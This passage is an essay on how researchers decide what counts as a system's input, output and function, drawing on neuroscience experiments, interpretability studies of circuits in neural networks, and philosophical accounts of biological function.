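There are three variables and three equations, so there is no input. An experimenter can create one by attaching an amplifier to cell 2 and controlling its voltage. Cell 2's own equation then no longer holds, which leaves two equations for three variables, so one variable is free. If $g_c$ is also 10 nanosiemens and she holds cell 2 at 10 mV above rest, cell 1 settles at 5 mV above rest. If she moves the amplifier to cell 1 and holds that at 10 mV above rest, cell 2 settles at 5 mV. Her choice of which equation to suspend alone determines which cell is the sender and which is the receiver.

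A continuously active network does not soon come to rest as passive cells do, but it too has as many equations as unknowns when its external input is absent or constant. A recurrent network of $N$ units then has $N$ equations for $N$ activations, so none of the activations is a free variable. Clamping a unit removes its equation and makes its activation a free variable, as it did for A in the three-unit loop.

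In this sense Maturana is right about an isolated network. It has no inputs until something suspends one of its laws, and its outputs are only whatever someone decides to read. But most of the systems Willems discusses are open. Outside influences affect them, and their starting conditions alone don't determine what they will do. Willems denies only that a description has to begin by sorting the variables into inputs and outputs. Raginsky (2023), in *Biological Autonomy*, compares the two traditions and argues that Willems's is a more fruitful basis for understanding organisms' autonomy. One advantage is that it lets a biologist say that the world affects a nervous system without specifying which variables are inputs.

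### Chemical synapses have a direction

The two cells with an electrical synapse are a favourable case for Maturana, because the junction works equally well both ways. Most synapses in a mammal's brain are chemical and work in only one direction. If an experimenter raises the voltage of the presynaptic cell far enough, it releases its messenger and the postsynaptic cell responds, but if she raises the voltage of the postsynaptic cell, the synapse does not pass the change back. Some postsynaptic cells do send slower chemical signals to the cells that drive them, but each of these signals is a further link with its own direction.

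A neuron that sends spikes down a long fibre affects the receiving cell, but what it sends depends very little on how that cell reacts, at least until a signal comes back by some other route. This asymmetry is part of the network's causal structure, that is, its wiring and response rules. It also limits how far Willems's conclusions apply to brains. He drew them for physical systems such as circuits and tanks of fluid, which he contrasted with signal processors, and such a neuron is closer to a signal processor.

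In Maturana's own thought experiment, an observer standing in the synaptic cleft takes the postsynaptic membrane for the sensory surface and the presynaptic membrane for the effector. The observer chose where to stand but not the direction of the signal. The two roles could not be swapped, because the messenger leaves the presynaptic membrane and acts on the postsynaptic one.

The direction of the synapses does not always determine which cell is the input stage and which is the output stage. Suppose three cells form a ring, each exciting the next through a chemical synapse. Every link has a direction, but no cell comes first. An observer who cuts the ring just before one cell will call that cell the input stage and the cell on the other side of the cut the output stage. If she cuts it one synapse further on, the next cell becomes the input stage.

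Once the observer has drawn a boundary, synapses that cross it inwards carry inputs, and those that cross it outwards carry outputs. Goguen and Varela (1991), in *Systems and Distinctions; Duality and Complementarity*, say that people divide the world into systems and environments for various purposes. According to Maturana, however, the observer only distinguishes a unit from its background, and the unit's organisation then defines the medium in which it operates.

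Moving the boundary can still greatly change which connections count as inputs, without changing the direction of any synapse. Histed estimates that at least half of the input synapses on an excitatory cortical cell come from its excitatory neighbours. If the boundary encloses only that cell, all of these synapses carry inputs. If it encloses the surrounding few millimetres of cortex, they are internal connections, and only fibres from further away carry inputs.

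### Receptors and muscles are anatomically distinct

Anatomy seems to provide a boundary that no observer has to choose. Light-sensitive cells in the retina have pigments that absorb light, and muscle fibres have proteins that make them contract. Most cells in the cortex have neither. An anatomist who knew nothing about an animal's behaviour could find the cells with these pigments or proteins and work out that the retina responds to light and muscle exerts force.

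Maturana, Mpodozis and Letelier (1995), in *Brain, Language and the Origin of Human Mental Functions*, answer that such cells have a "double identity". As elements of the nervous system they take part in its closed activity, and as parts of the organism they belong to the surfaces through which the organism meets its surroundings. Strictly speaking, they argue, the nervous system does not interact with the outside world at all. The organism does. (They treat intention in a similar way, as an observer's commentary on behaviour.)

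This reply concedes a good deal, because if the organism has sensory and effector surfaces, it has places of input and output that an observer discovers. For the nervous system, the reply depends on closing the loop through the environment, and the word "closed" can mislead here. Suppose a drug prevents an animal's muscles from responding to its nerves. A flash of lightning would still change the activity in its visual system, although nothing the animal did caused the flash. In Willems's terms, the light is a free variable with respect to the laws of the nervous system. To remove that freedom, one would have to add equations for the weather, other animals and everything else that affects what the animal senses. The resulting system would be autonomous, but it would model much more than a nervous system.

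Behaviour does affect the nervous system's later inputs through the environment, and *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity* showed that cutting this loop can change a neuron's apparent input-output function. But the light reaching the eyes doesn't all count as the nervous system's own activity just because behaviour influences some of it.

Anatomy largely determines where a whole organism's inputs and outputs are, but it determines less clearly which variables they are. Willems asks whether a driver's input at the steering wheel is the torque or the angle, since both are present at the same place. A similar question applies to muscles. Nerve activity changes a muscle's length when the muscle lifts a constant weight, because the load sets the force, but it changes the force when a clamp holds the length constant. There is little doubt that light is an input to the eye,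 because light affects the retina and the retina has almost no effect on the light's source. It is less clear which variable is the input when a fingertip presses on a table, because the fingertip's position and force both depend on the finger and the table.

The inputs also depend on whether the boundary is drawn around the organism or around its nervous system. A blood-pressure receptor in an artery wall provides input to the nervous system from inside the organism. Maturana and colleagues include such internal surfaces. They also list hormones among the influences on nerve cells, and a hormone can reach a cell deep in the brain through the blood, without passing through a sense organ or a synapse. A list of sensory receptors would therefore omit some of the ways the rest of the body affects the brain.

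### Inside the brain

The inputs and outputs of a region deep in the brain are mostly fibres from and to other regions, often the same ones. The region usually has no light receptors or muscles to mark its edges. For example, the hippocampus, which is important for memory, receives much of its input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and sends much of its output back there. A researcher who draws a boundary around the hippocampus can tell the incoming fibres from the outgoing ones by the direction of their synapses. Drawing the boundary around both regions is also anatomically correct, but it makes those same fibres the internal wiring of a loop.

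The organism's surfaces can still help to order the regions close to them. The relay station that supplies the visual cortex also receives many fibres back from it, so the direction of the connections alone doesn't put either one first. But by the shortest route, a signal from the retina's light-sensitive cells crosses three synapses to reach the relay cells and four to reach cells in the cortex. This is a reason to call the relay the input and the returning fibres feedback, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interests as long as the question is about what happens to signals from the eye.

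Counting synapses is less informative for the hippocampus. Signals from several senses reach it by different routes, and so do the effects of its own earlier activity. The signal from a flash of light may pass through many already active loops before it arrives, and its effect will depend on what those loops were doing. Even researchers who agree on a boundary have to decide which incoming fibres to treat as the input. A researcher studying navigation might vary the signals that carry information about the animal's position and hold constant those that depend on its alertness. A researcher studying sleep might do the reverse. Both sets of fibres run into the hippocampus, so the direction of the synapses is no reason to choose one set over the other.

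## How much do the functions that researchers assign depend on what they choose to measure?

The task that researchers give an animal can change what the cells in its hippocampus seem to be for. Neuroscientists have long known that many of these cells are "place cells", which fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2017, Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank instead had rats use a joystick to move a tone along a range of frequencies. Some cells in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex fired at particular frequencies, much as place cells fire at particular places, and some of these cells also belonged to the known spatial types.

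The output is a cell's firing rate in both sorts of experiment, but the input is position in one and sound frequency in the other. If Aronov, Nevers and Tank had only recorded from rats moving around, they would have found place cells. Someone who had only used the joystick task might have named the same cells after pitch. Both descriptions can be true of one cell, so it would be a mistake to conclude from either experiment alone that the cell does nothing else.

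### A chip with known functions

A description of what a brain cell does is hard to check because nobody has an independent account to compare it with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This chip and its close relatives ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games.

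Neuroscientists learn about a brain area by seeing what an animal can no longer do when the area is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged the simulated chip by holding one transistor at a time permanently on, which is a form of clamping. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and they counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

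| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published numbers add up to one more than the chip has.)

Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors belong to simple general-purpose circuits, such as those that add two numbers. A transistor stuck on disrupts a program only when the program requires it to be off. If the opening instructions of Donkey Kong require it to be off and those of the other two games don't, an ordinary part of an adder will appear to be specific to Donkey Kong.

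The list of 186 depends on the choices behind it. A fourth game would probably also have needed some of these transistors, and some of the 1,565 that seemed useless would probably have looked specific to that game. Jonas and Kording tried Asteroids but kept only the three games that reliably produced pictures. They could not play the games, so a transistor that matters only when the player fires would have seemed useless. Holding transistors off instead of on could have given a different list.

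They also found misleading correlations. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the chip's most recently displayed pixel, as a physiologist compares a cell's firing with the brightness of a stimulus. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five that they present is directly connected with the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

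They also used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But for Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Jonas and Kording concede that a brain is very different from a processor and that they used the methods naively. They think they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. The results might then have shown a transistor's place in an adder. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against inferring a part's function from its effect on a few complicated behaviours than against damage experiments in general.

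When a certain transistor is stuck on, Donkey Kong cannot draw its first frame, regardless of who is observing. But the transistor is not specialised for Donkey Kong, and the chip's wiring shows why. We do not need to say that its function depends on whether the observer is a gamer or an engineer.

### Movements that the task did not require

No wiring diagram answers the question as clearly for a mouse's brain, but researchers can measure more of what the mouse is doing. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, trained mice to grasp handles, tell whether a series of clicks or flashes came from the left or the right, wait a second, and lick a spout on that side for water. A researcher studying decisions would normally relate brain activity to the stimulus, the choice and the lick. Musall and colleagues also filmed the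 mice and measured movements that the task did not require, such as whisking and nose twitches.

The researchers recorded activity across the upper surface of the cortex and fitted a linear model, which predicts activity from a weighted sum of the measured variables. In 22 sessions with 11 mice, the full model predicted 41.2 per cent of the variance (the rises and falls in activity) in data held back from the fit. The researchers then measured how much each group of variables predicted by itself, and how much less the full model predicted when they scrambled that group.

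| Variables | Variance predicted alone | Variance lost without them |
|---|---|---|
| Task (stimulus, choice and so on) | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Instructed movements (handles, licking) | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

If the researchers had measured only the task, they would have had no reason to doubt that it accounted for the whole 17.6 per cent. But movement could also explain nearly all of that variance, because the mice moved in similar ways at similar points in each trial. The three figures in the last column add up to 24.3, so more than one group of variables can predict about 17 of the 41.2 percentage points. The researchers cannot tell from these data how much of that share comes from thinking about the task and how much from moving.

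Averaging over trials, the usual way to remove noise, does not solve the problem. The task variables predicted the averages almost perfectly, but uninstructed movements also predicted them well. In a frontal area that helps to control licking, average activity rose steadily until the mouse responded, which could be mistaken for a decision forming. Musall and colleagues used the differences between single trials to separate the contributions to this rise. The task accounted for the increase during the stimulus, uninstructed movements for an increase during the wait, and instructed movements for the last part. They also found individual cells with similar averages whose activity reflected different things, such as the task in one cell and uninstructed movements in another.

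"Accounted for" is a statistical term here. Activity that goes with a movement may help to produce it, carry a copy of the command to other areas, or result from the feeling of moving. It may also reflect arousal, which changes at the same time. Musall and colleagues doubt that arousal explains most of the activity, because different movements went with activity in different places and at different delays. They recommend further controls, such as inactivating an area to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

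Mice with no task show a similar pattern. Researchers recorded about 11,000 visual cortex cells at a time in mice that ran on a floating ball, mostly in darkness. A model given running speed, pupil size and whisking predicted 11 per cent of the variance in the main patterns of activity, while sixteen measures of facial movement, extracted from video, predicted 21 per cent. A researcher who used only the first three measures would therefore have found that behaviour predicted about half as much of this variance.

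Surveys of many brain areas at once have made it harder to assign each area one job. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of these surveys, reports that neurons in nearly all of 42 regions responded non-specifically during a visual task, and that what an area represents can depend on what the animal is doing. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) present a larger survey by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that gave 139 mice the same decision task and recorded from 279 brain areas. Signals about the visual stimulus appeared first in the classical visual areas, while signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. If researchers had mapped only the movement signals, the results would have suggested that nearly the whole brain does the same thing, rather than the few specialised areas that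 a map of the stimulus signals would have shown.

The functions researchers assign can also depend on which signal they record. Meyer-Baese, Jaeger and Keilholz (2026), in *Behavior Differentially Shapes Spontaneous Cortical Network Dynamics Across Frequencies*, imaged voltage and blood flow simultaneously in the cortex of awake mice. In the blood-flow signal and in slow voltage changes, behaviour mainly affected how long the network stayed in a given state. In faster voltage changes, the network's structure was stable and behaviour affected how its states were expressed. Imaging blood flow alone would have shown only the first of these effects.

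In a continuously active network, the activity already under way can also count as an input. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, found a slowly rotating pattern of activity in resting mice. When a randomly timed cue arrived, the point the rotation had reached predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. A researcher who counts the cue as the only input must treat the missed responses as noise, but including the network's state when the cue arrived partly explains them, even though no signal from outside the animal has changed.

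### Brette's objection to neural codes

The neuroscientist Romain Brette sees a more basic problem than incomplete measurements. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), he objects to the common practice of saying that neurons "encode" things. He argues, among other things, that a neural code relates activity to a variable the experimenter has chosen, and that the relation holds only while other details of the experiment stay fixed.

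Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes for a vertical edge at full contrast and 10 for an edge tilted by 30 degrees, and halving the contrast halves the response. An experimenter who always uses full contrast can tell from a count of 10 that the edge is tilted. But a vertical edge at half contrast also produces 10 spikes, so she can decode the tilt only because she already knows the contrast, which she couldn't get from the spike count. For another experimenter, who varies only the contrast of vertical edges, the same 10 spikes encode contrast.

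The statement "this cell encodes tilt" is incomplete unless it specifies what else was allowed to vary, such as contrast. The cell could still carry information about tilt, since other cells may respond differently to tilt and contrast, and the rest of the brain could combine their signals.

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply to two other parts of Brette's argument. Brette argues that only a whole organism has functions in any meaningful sense, since an analysis of a neuron's code ignores the animal's goals. He also argues that coding assumes a chain from input to encoder to decoder to output, whereas causation in the brain is circular. He compares the brain to a tent, whose parts hold one another up.

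Barack and Jaegle answer the point about goals by citing causal-role functions, which Cummins defined without mentioning goals. Even where goals matter, they say, a part can serve the goals of the whole, as the kidneys do when they clean the blood. A researcher can also choose variables for a code with the animal's survival in mind. More generally, they think that explaining a psychological capacity requires breaking it down into simpler ones. Each step should leave less psychology to explain, until neuroscience can describe what the lowest parts do without any psychology.

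They argue that one-way relations between pairs of parts can combine to produce circular causation in the whole. In the three-unit loop, for example, each of the four links runs one way, yet A affects itself through C. They add that a description can take the form of a chain even if the mechanism it describes does not, and that engineers routinely approximate continuous, looping systems by repeating simple one-way steps.

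These replies are good reasons to keep assigning functions to parts. But loops limit what one can learn from pairs of parts, because cutting a loop can change how its cells respond. Barack and Jaegle defend decomposition, but its results still depend on which capacity and variables the experimenter chooses.

### How a test can change the circuit it finds

Researchers who study artificial networks can read every activation and set it to any value, which neuroscientists cannot do in a brain. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the algorithm by which a trained network reaches its answers. They often look first for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that can reproduce some behaviour of the whole network. To test whether a component belongs to the circuit, they ablate it, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative one, and see whether the output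 changes. They have to choose the test inputs, a measure of the output, and a replacement value, and each choice can change which circuit they find.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a common test for language models called indirect object identification. A prompt (the text given to the model) might introduce Juana and then Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". If the second person does the giving in every prompt, a circuit that simply copies the name mentioned first will get a perfect score. If the first person does the giving in half the prompts, that circuit will fail on those, and a researcher will have to include in the circuit whatever distinguishes the two forms.

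The measure of success can also reverse a verdict. These invented figures give the probability of each continuation according to a whole model and two candidate circuits:

| | Juana | Kristi | Most likely other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 60% | 30% | 2% |
| Circuit with the right top answer | 35% | 30% | 5% |
| Circuit with the right ratio | 6% | 3% | 40% |

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a circuit's error as the fraction of inputs on which its answer differs from the model's:

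$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

Here $S(x)$ is the circuit's answer to input $x$, $g(x)$ is the model's, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If the answer is the most likely word, the circuit that gives Juana 35 per cent makes no error on this prompt, but the circuit that gives Juana 6 per cent does. Many researchers instead compare only the two names. The whole model makes Juana twice as likely as Kristi, and the 6 per cent circuit preserves that ratio exactly, while the 35 per cent circuit nearly loses it. A measure that compares all the probabilities would show that both circuits differ from the model.

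In ablation, whether a unit looks essential can depend on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose an output unit switches on when $u + k$ is greater than 1.5, where $u$ is 0 or 1 depending on the input and $k$ is always 1. Setting $k$ to zero keeps the output off for every input, so $k$ looks essential. Replacing $k$ with its average over all inputs, or with its value for another input, changes nothing, so $k$ looks useless. These results are consistent because the output needs $k$ to be at its usual level, but $k$ carries no information about the input. A researcher who reports only whether $k$ is "in the circuit" leaves out which of these facts she tested.

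### More than 45,000 explanations of one small network

Even after researchers fix all these choices, the evidence may fit many explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, using two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. When they removed everything outside each candidate circuit, 85 of the candidates still computed XOR without error.

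They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates by dividing each unit's activations into a range that counts as 0 and a range that counts as 1. An interpretation passed if the gates' values were consistent from layer to layer. They found 45,543 passing interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each might run. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including some for both algorithms.

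A still smaller network makes it clear where the surplus comes from. Let the inputs $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let the network compute

$$h_1 = a + b \qquad h_2 = (a+b)^2 \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2$$

with an output above 0.5 counting as 1.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The network computes XOR, which is the same as "OR but not AND". Each hidden unit has three levels of activation, and it is an OR gate if the middle level counts as 1 and an AND gate if it counts as 0. Researchers can therefore say that $h_1$ computes OR and $h_2$ computes AND, or the reverse, and both descriptions fit every row of the table.

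One intervention that distinguishes the two stories is to run the network on (0, 1) but set $h_1$ to 2, its value for (1, 1). If $h_1$ is the OR gate, the gate's value is still 1, so the answer should stay 1. If $h_1$ is the AND gate, the gate's value changes from 0 to 1, so the answer should become 0. The network outputs $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, which counts as 1, so the second story is wrong. The first story is also correct for every other combination of the two units' activations.

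Using interventions of this kind, Méloux and colleagues found more than one explanation. They repeated the experiment with many networks and several logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between an algorithm and the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

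The number of explanations fell as networks were trained to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four, possibly because the networks had less spare capacity. Simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

These were toy networks, and the numbers for a large language model could be very different. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

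Another response is that nobody needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics warned that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network operates. The defenders replied, in part, that their explanation still let them predict and control the network's behaviour. That is a fair reply if the goal is prediction and control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which pathway the network normally uses.

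### Mappings that fit almost any network

Sutter and colleagues examine what happens when researchers can also choose how to translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. They study causal abstraction, the idea that a network carries out an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. A variable in the algorithm may correspond to a pattern spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, which reversibly translates a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable.

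The test has the following steps:

1. Run the network on one input and translate the activations of a layer.
2. Replace the numbers that stand for the variable with those from a run on a second input.
3. Translate back and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the answers.

The share of answers that agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Most researchers use a linear map, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, if four assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must give different activations in every layer. For each possible answer, every layer must have a pattern of activations that leads to it. The network must also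 have room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

The assumptions suggest why this works. If the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable. If the network can produce every answer, the map can also set the activations to produce whichever answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses the network as a lookup table.

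The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned to identify indirect objects. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of items were alike, the relevant variables had seemed easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third when the maps were linear. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

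A match can still be hard to find. One algorithm for the small network never got above about 50 per cent, even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but nothing guarantees that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect knowledge of the network.

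Trained and untrained networks differ again when the maps' complexity is limited. In the language model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the simpler non-linear maps needed some training to succeed. Given a scale of complexity, how complex a map must be for the algorithm to fit is therefore a fact about the network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Philosophers similarly worry that almost any physical system might count as carrying out any computation.

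### Three sources of disagreement

Two researchers may assign different functions to the same part and both be right, because the part does several things. In the visual cortex recordings from running mice, the same population of cells carried information about pictures and about movement, so one researcher could call it a picture detector and another a record of movement. When the mice saw 32 different pictures, a decoder that used only the combinations of activity specific to pictures misidentified about 10 per cent of them. With combinations specific to behaviour, it misidentified about 57 per cent, no better than with combinations chosen at random.

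Some of the surplus circuits that Méloux and colleagues found are like this too. If 85 subsets of a network can each compute XOR alone, that number reflects the network's redundancy, and more data would not reduce it to one. A researcher makes a mistake only if she presents one of these subsets as the network's only circuit for XOR.

At other times the claims conflict and the evidence is insufficient. The chip's transistors are not specialised for Donkey Kong, and testing more games would have revealed the mistake. The activity that Musall and colleagues could attribute either to the task or to movement may have a definite cause that a linear model cannot identify. Such disagreements arise because someone has drawn a conclusion too early or nobody has yet done the right experiment, so they are not evidence that functions depend on the observer.

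In other cases, only the description differs. If one researcher writes 1 for a high activation and 0 for a low one, and another does the reverse, the first one's AND gate is the second one's OR gate, but they agree about every activation and the effect of every intervention. Méloux and colleagues excluded such relabellings from their count of 45,543 interpretations, so those interpretations differ in more than their labels. They also mention a harder case from physics. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make identical predictions but seem to describe different basic quantities, and philosophers disagree about whether such theories are really rivals.

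Insufficient evidence can easily look like a difference in description, because in both cases the existing data fit two accounts equally well. Telling the two cases apart takes a new experiment, or at least a clear idea of one. For someone who could only watch the network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, which unit to call OR would seem to be a matter of wording, but setting $h_1$ to 2 once is enough to show that it isn't.

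## Can evolution, training or self-maintenance settle what a part is for?

An experiment can show that a unit in a network works as an OR gate, but not that the unit is there to be one. Neuroscientists often seem to mean something like the stronger claim. If a cell is *for* holding a memory, then something has gone wrong when it stops holding one, and holding memories may be why animals have such cells. Neither claim follows from even a complete list of the cell's present effects. Either the person describing the cell adds them, or they come from something else about the cell, such as its past.

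### Causes without functions

Searle thinks that functions are added by whoever describes the system. He says it is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, and also that the movement of the blood helps to keep the animal alive. Someone who then calls pumping the heart's function is judging these causal facts by a standard on which survival is good, not discovering another intrinsic fact. On his view, the same heart would have other functions under other standards. If people valued glorifying God by making thumping noises above everything else, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. If they valued death above everything else, one function of cancer would be to speed it up.

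Part of his evidence is that people speak of heart disease and of better and worse hearts, but not of better and worse stones, unless somebody is using a stone as a paperweight or a weapon. He accepts that biologists can discover what the heart is for, because they take it for granted that survival and reproduction are valuable. But he thinks they discover only causes, and that the parts of nature that aren't conscious have no functions of their own.

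Searle also takes it as a sign that functions involve a mind that a true statement about a function can become false when the same activity is described differently. The function of oars is to row with, and rowing consists in pressing on water relative to a fixed fulcrum, but he denies that the function of oars is to press on water relative to a fixed fulcrum. Statements about causes stay true under such a change. If rowing moves the boat, then so does pressing on the water in that way. This evidence seems weak, because the quality of an explanation can also depend on how an event is described. "The alarm rang because the room reached 60 degrees" may be a good explanation, while "the alarm rang because the thing the engineer dreaded happened" is a poor one, even if both refer to the same event. It doesn't follow that the alarm's cause depends on anyone's mind.

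Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, also make functions depend on the observer, but without appealing to values. They define a living system as a network of processes that produces its own components. The definition refers only to how the components are related and how they change. A component gets a function when an observer considers it as part of something larger and treats some state of that larger thing as the goal. They accept that such descriptions can help a listener, but think they explain nothing about how the system works. Maturana had used this kind of language himself when he and his colleagues described cells in the frog's retina as feature detectors and wrote about the detection of prey and enemies.

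A cell's next state depends on its present state and its inputs, not on what the cell is for. But a fact that makes no difference to how something works now can still be independent of any observer. A coin rolls the same way whether it was struck in 1950 or 1960, yet the date is still a fact. If functions are facts about the past, Maturana and Varela's argument doesn't show that they depend on an observer.

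### History instead of an observer

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed similar ideas into the selected-effect account, in which X is there because it was selected for doing Z. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that this account explains all three things he thinks a theory of function should explain.

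- **The difference between a function and a lucky accident.** A nose helps its owner to breathe and also holds up her glasses, but only breathing is a function.
- **Why the part exists.** Biologists who say that a zebra's stripes are for deterring biting flies are also trying to explain why zebras have stripes.
- **Malfunction.** A broken arm still has its function, although it can't perform it.

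Cummins objected to explaining a part's presence by its function. He thought that explaining why a heart is there by what it does is like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. In his view, a function can explain why something is there only if somebody put it there for a reason. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* replies that functions can also help to explain the presence of evolved parts. The reply works if we keep generations separate, because the pumping of my ancestors' hearts, not of my own, helps to explain why I have one.

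The first of Searle's three objections is that the heart would still be for pumping blood even if every theory about how hearts came to be copied, including Darwin's, turned out to be false. Millikan and Garson can both answer that they are not analysing everyday speech. Garson compares his theory to the statement that water is H₂O, which people could not have learned by examining what they meant by "water". Similarly, William Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what makes it a function.

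The second objection is that colds would have the function of spreading cold germs, since there would be no colds if they didn't spread the germs. This seems less absurd if we ask whose function it is. Viruses that made people sneeze may have spread better, in which case provoking sneezes could be a function of something in the virus, though not of anything in the patient.

Searle's last objection is that no causal history can explain why a heart that fails to pump is a *bad* heart. Garson uses "normative" in a thinner sense, meaning only that a part can have a function it cannot perform. A part's history supplies a standard in this sense, but not a reason to care whether the part meets it. If Searle insists that "function" must include such a reason, he and Garson are partly using the word differently. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists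 need a notion of normal function to explain how bodies and brains operate, even if the history behind it has no causal power in the present.

We can test the account on a hypothetical neuron in a recurrent circuit of a hunting animal. When prey vanishes behind grass, the circuit keeps the neuron firing for a few seconds, which helps the animal remember where the prey was. The animal has this neuron because similar neurons helped its ancestors catch more prey. But the firing fades slowly, and in this animal another circuit has begun to use the fading to judge how long ago the prey vanished, which no ancestor did. Selection therefore favoured the neuron's contribution to memory, but the neuron now also contributes to timing.

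On the selected-effect account, the neuron is for memory, even if its contribution to timing now matters more to the animal. That contribution is a lucky accident, like a nose's ability to hold up glasses. On this account, the neuron's function doesn't depend on any observer's interests.

But it is less clear from the history how to describe the selected effect. In the ancestors, the neuron recorded where prey had been. It also recorded where small moving things had been, and in their surroundings these were usually prey. Suppose the neuron now stores the position of a windblown leaf. It is malfunctioning if its function is to remember where prey was, but working properly if its function is to remember where small moving things were. Both descriptions fit what helped the ancestors succeed, so knowing everything about their lives might not tell us which one to use.

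### Competition between synapses

The circuit that judges time is too new for evolution to have given it a function. Garson argues that a brain can acquire functions within a single lifetime, because synapses compete. He drops the requirement that a part must have been copied, and defines its function as whatever it did that helped it to be reproduced *or retained* in preference to others in a population.

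Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Most cells in a certain layer of a normal kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If experimenters covered one eye from birth, then after a few months most of these cells responded only to the other eye, and they stayed that way after the patch came off. Disuse alone doesn't explain this change, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that responded to both. The active synapses from the open eye must somehow have displaced the others. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquired a new function, to carry visual information to the rest of the brain.

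That description may go beyond the evidence. If the synapses won because they were more active, equally active synapses carrying noise might have won too. Neuroscientists also disagree about how often such competition occurs. *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) reviews a more ambitious theory, dating from 1978, in which selection operates on whole groups of neurons.

For the hunting animal, whether helping with timing is a function now depends on how the neuron became connected to the timing circuit. If its synapse replaced a competing one because its fading signal was useful for judging time, then the synapse has the function of helping with timing, although evolution never favoured this. If it replaced the other synapse merely because it was more active, its contribution to timing is still accidental. The synapse may also have had no competitor and grown stronger under Hebb's rule, by which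 a connection strengthens when one neuron frequently activates another. Garson holds that without competition, this strengthening creates no new function and at most amplifies an existing one.

He insists on competition because otherwise too many things would have functions. Hard rocks outlast soft ones on a beach, but nobody thinks that rocks are hard *in order to* last. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population, since the survival of one makes no difference to the others. What if they lie in a heap and grind one another down? He borrows a measure of how closely the members of a group affect each other's chances:

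$$\text{linkage} = \frac{\text{pairs that affect each other}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

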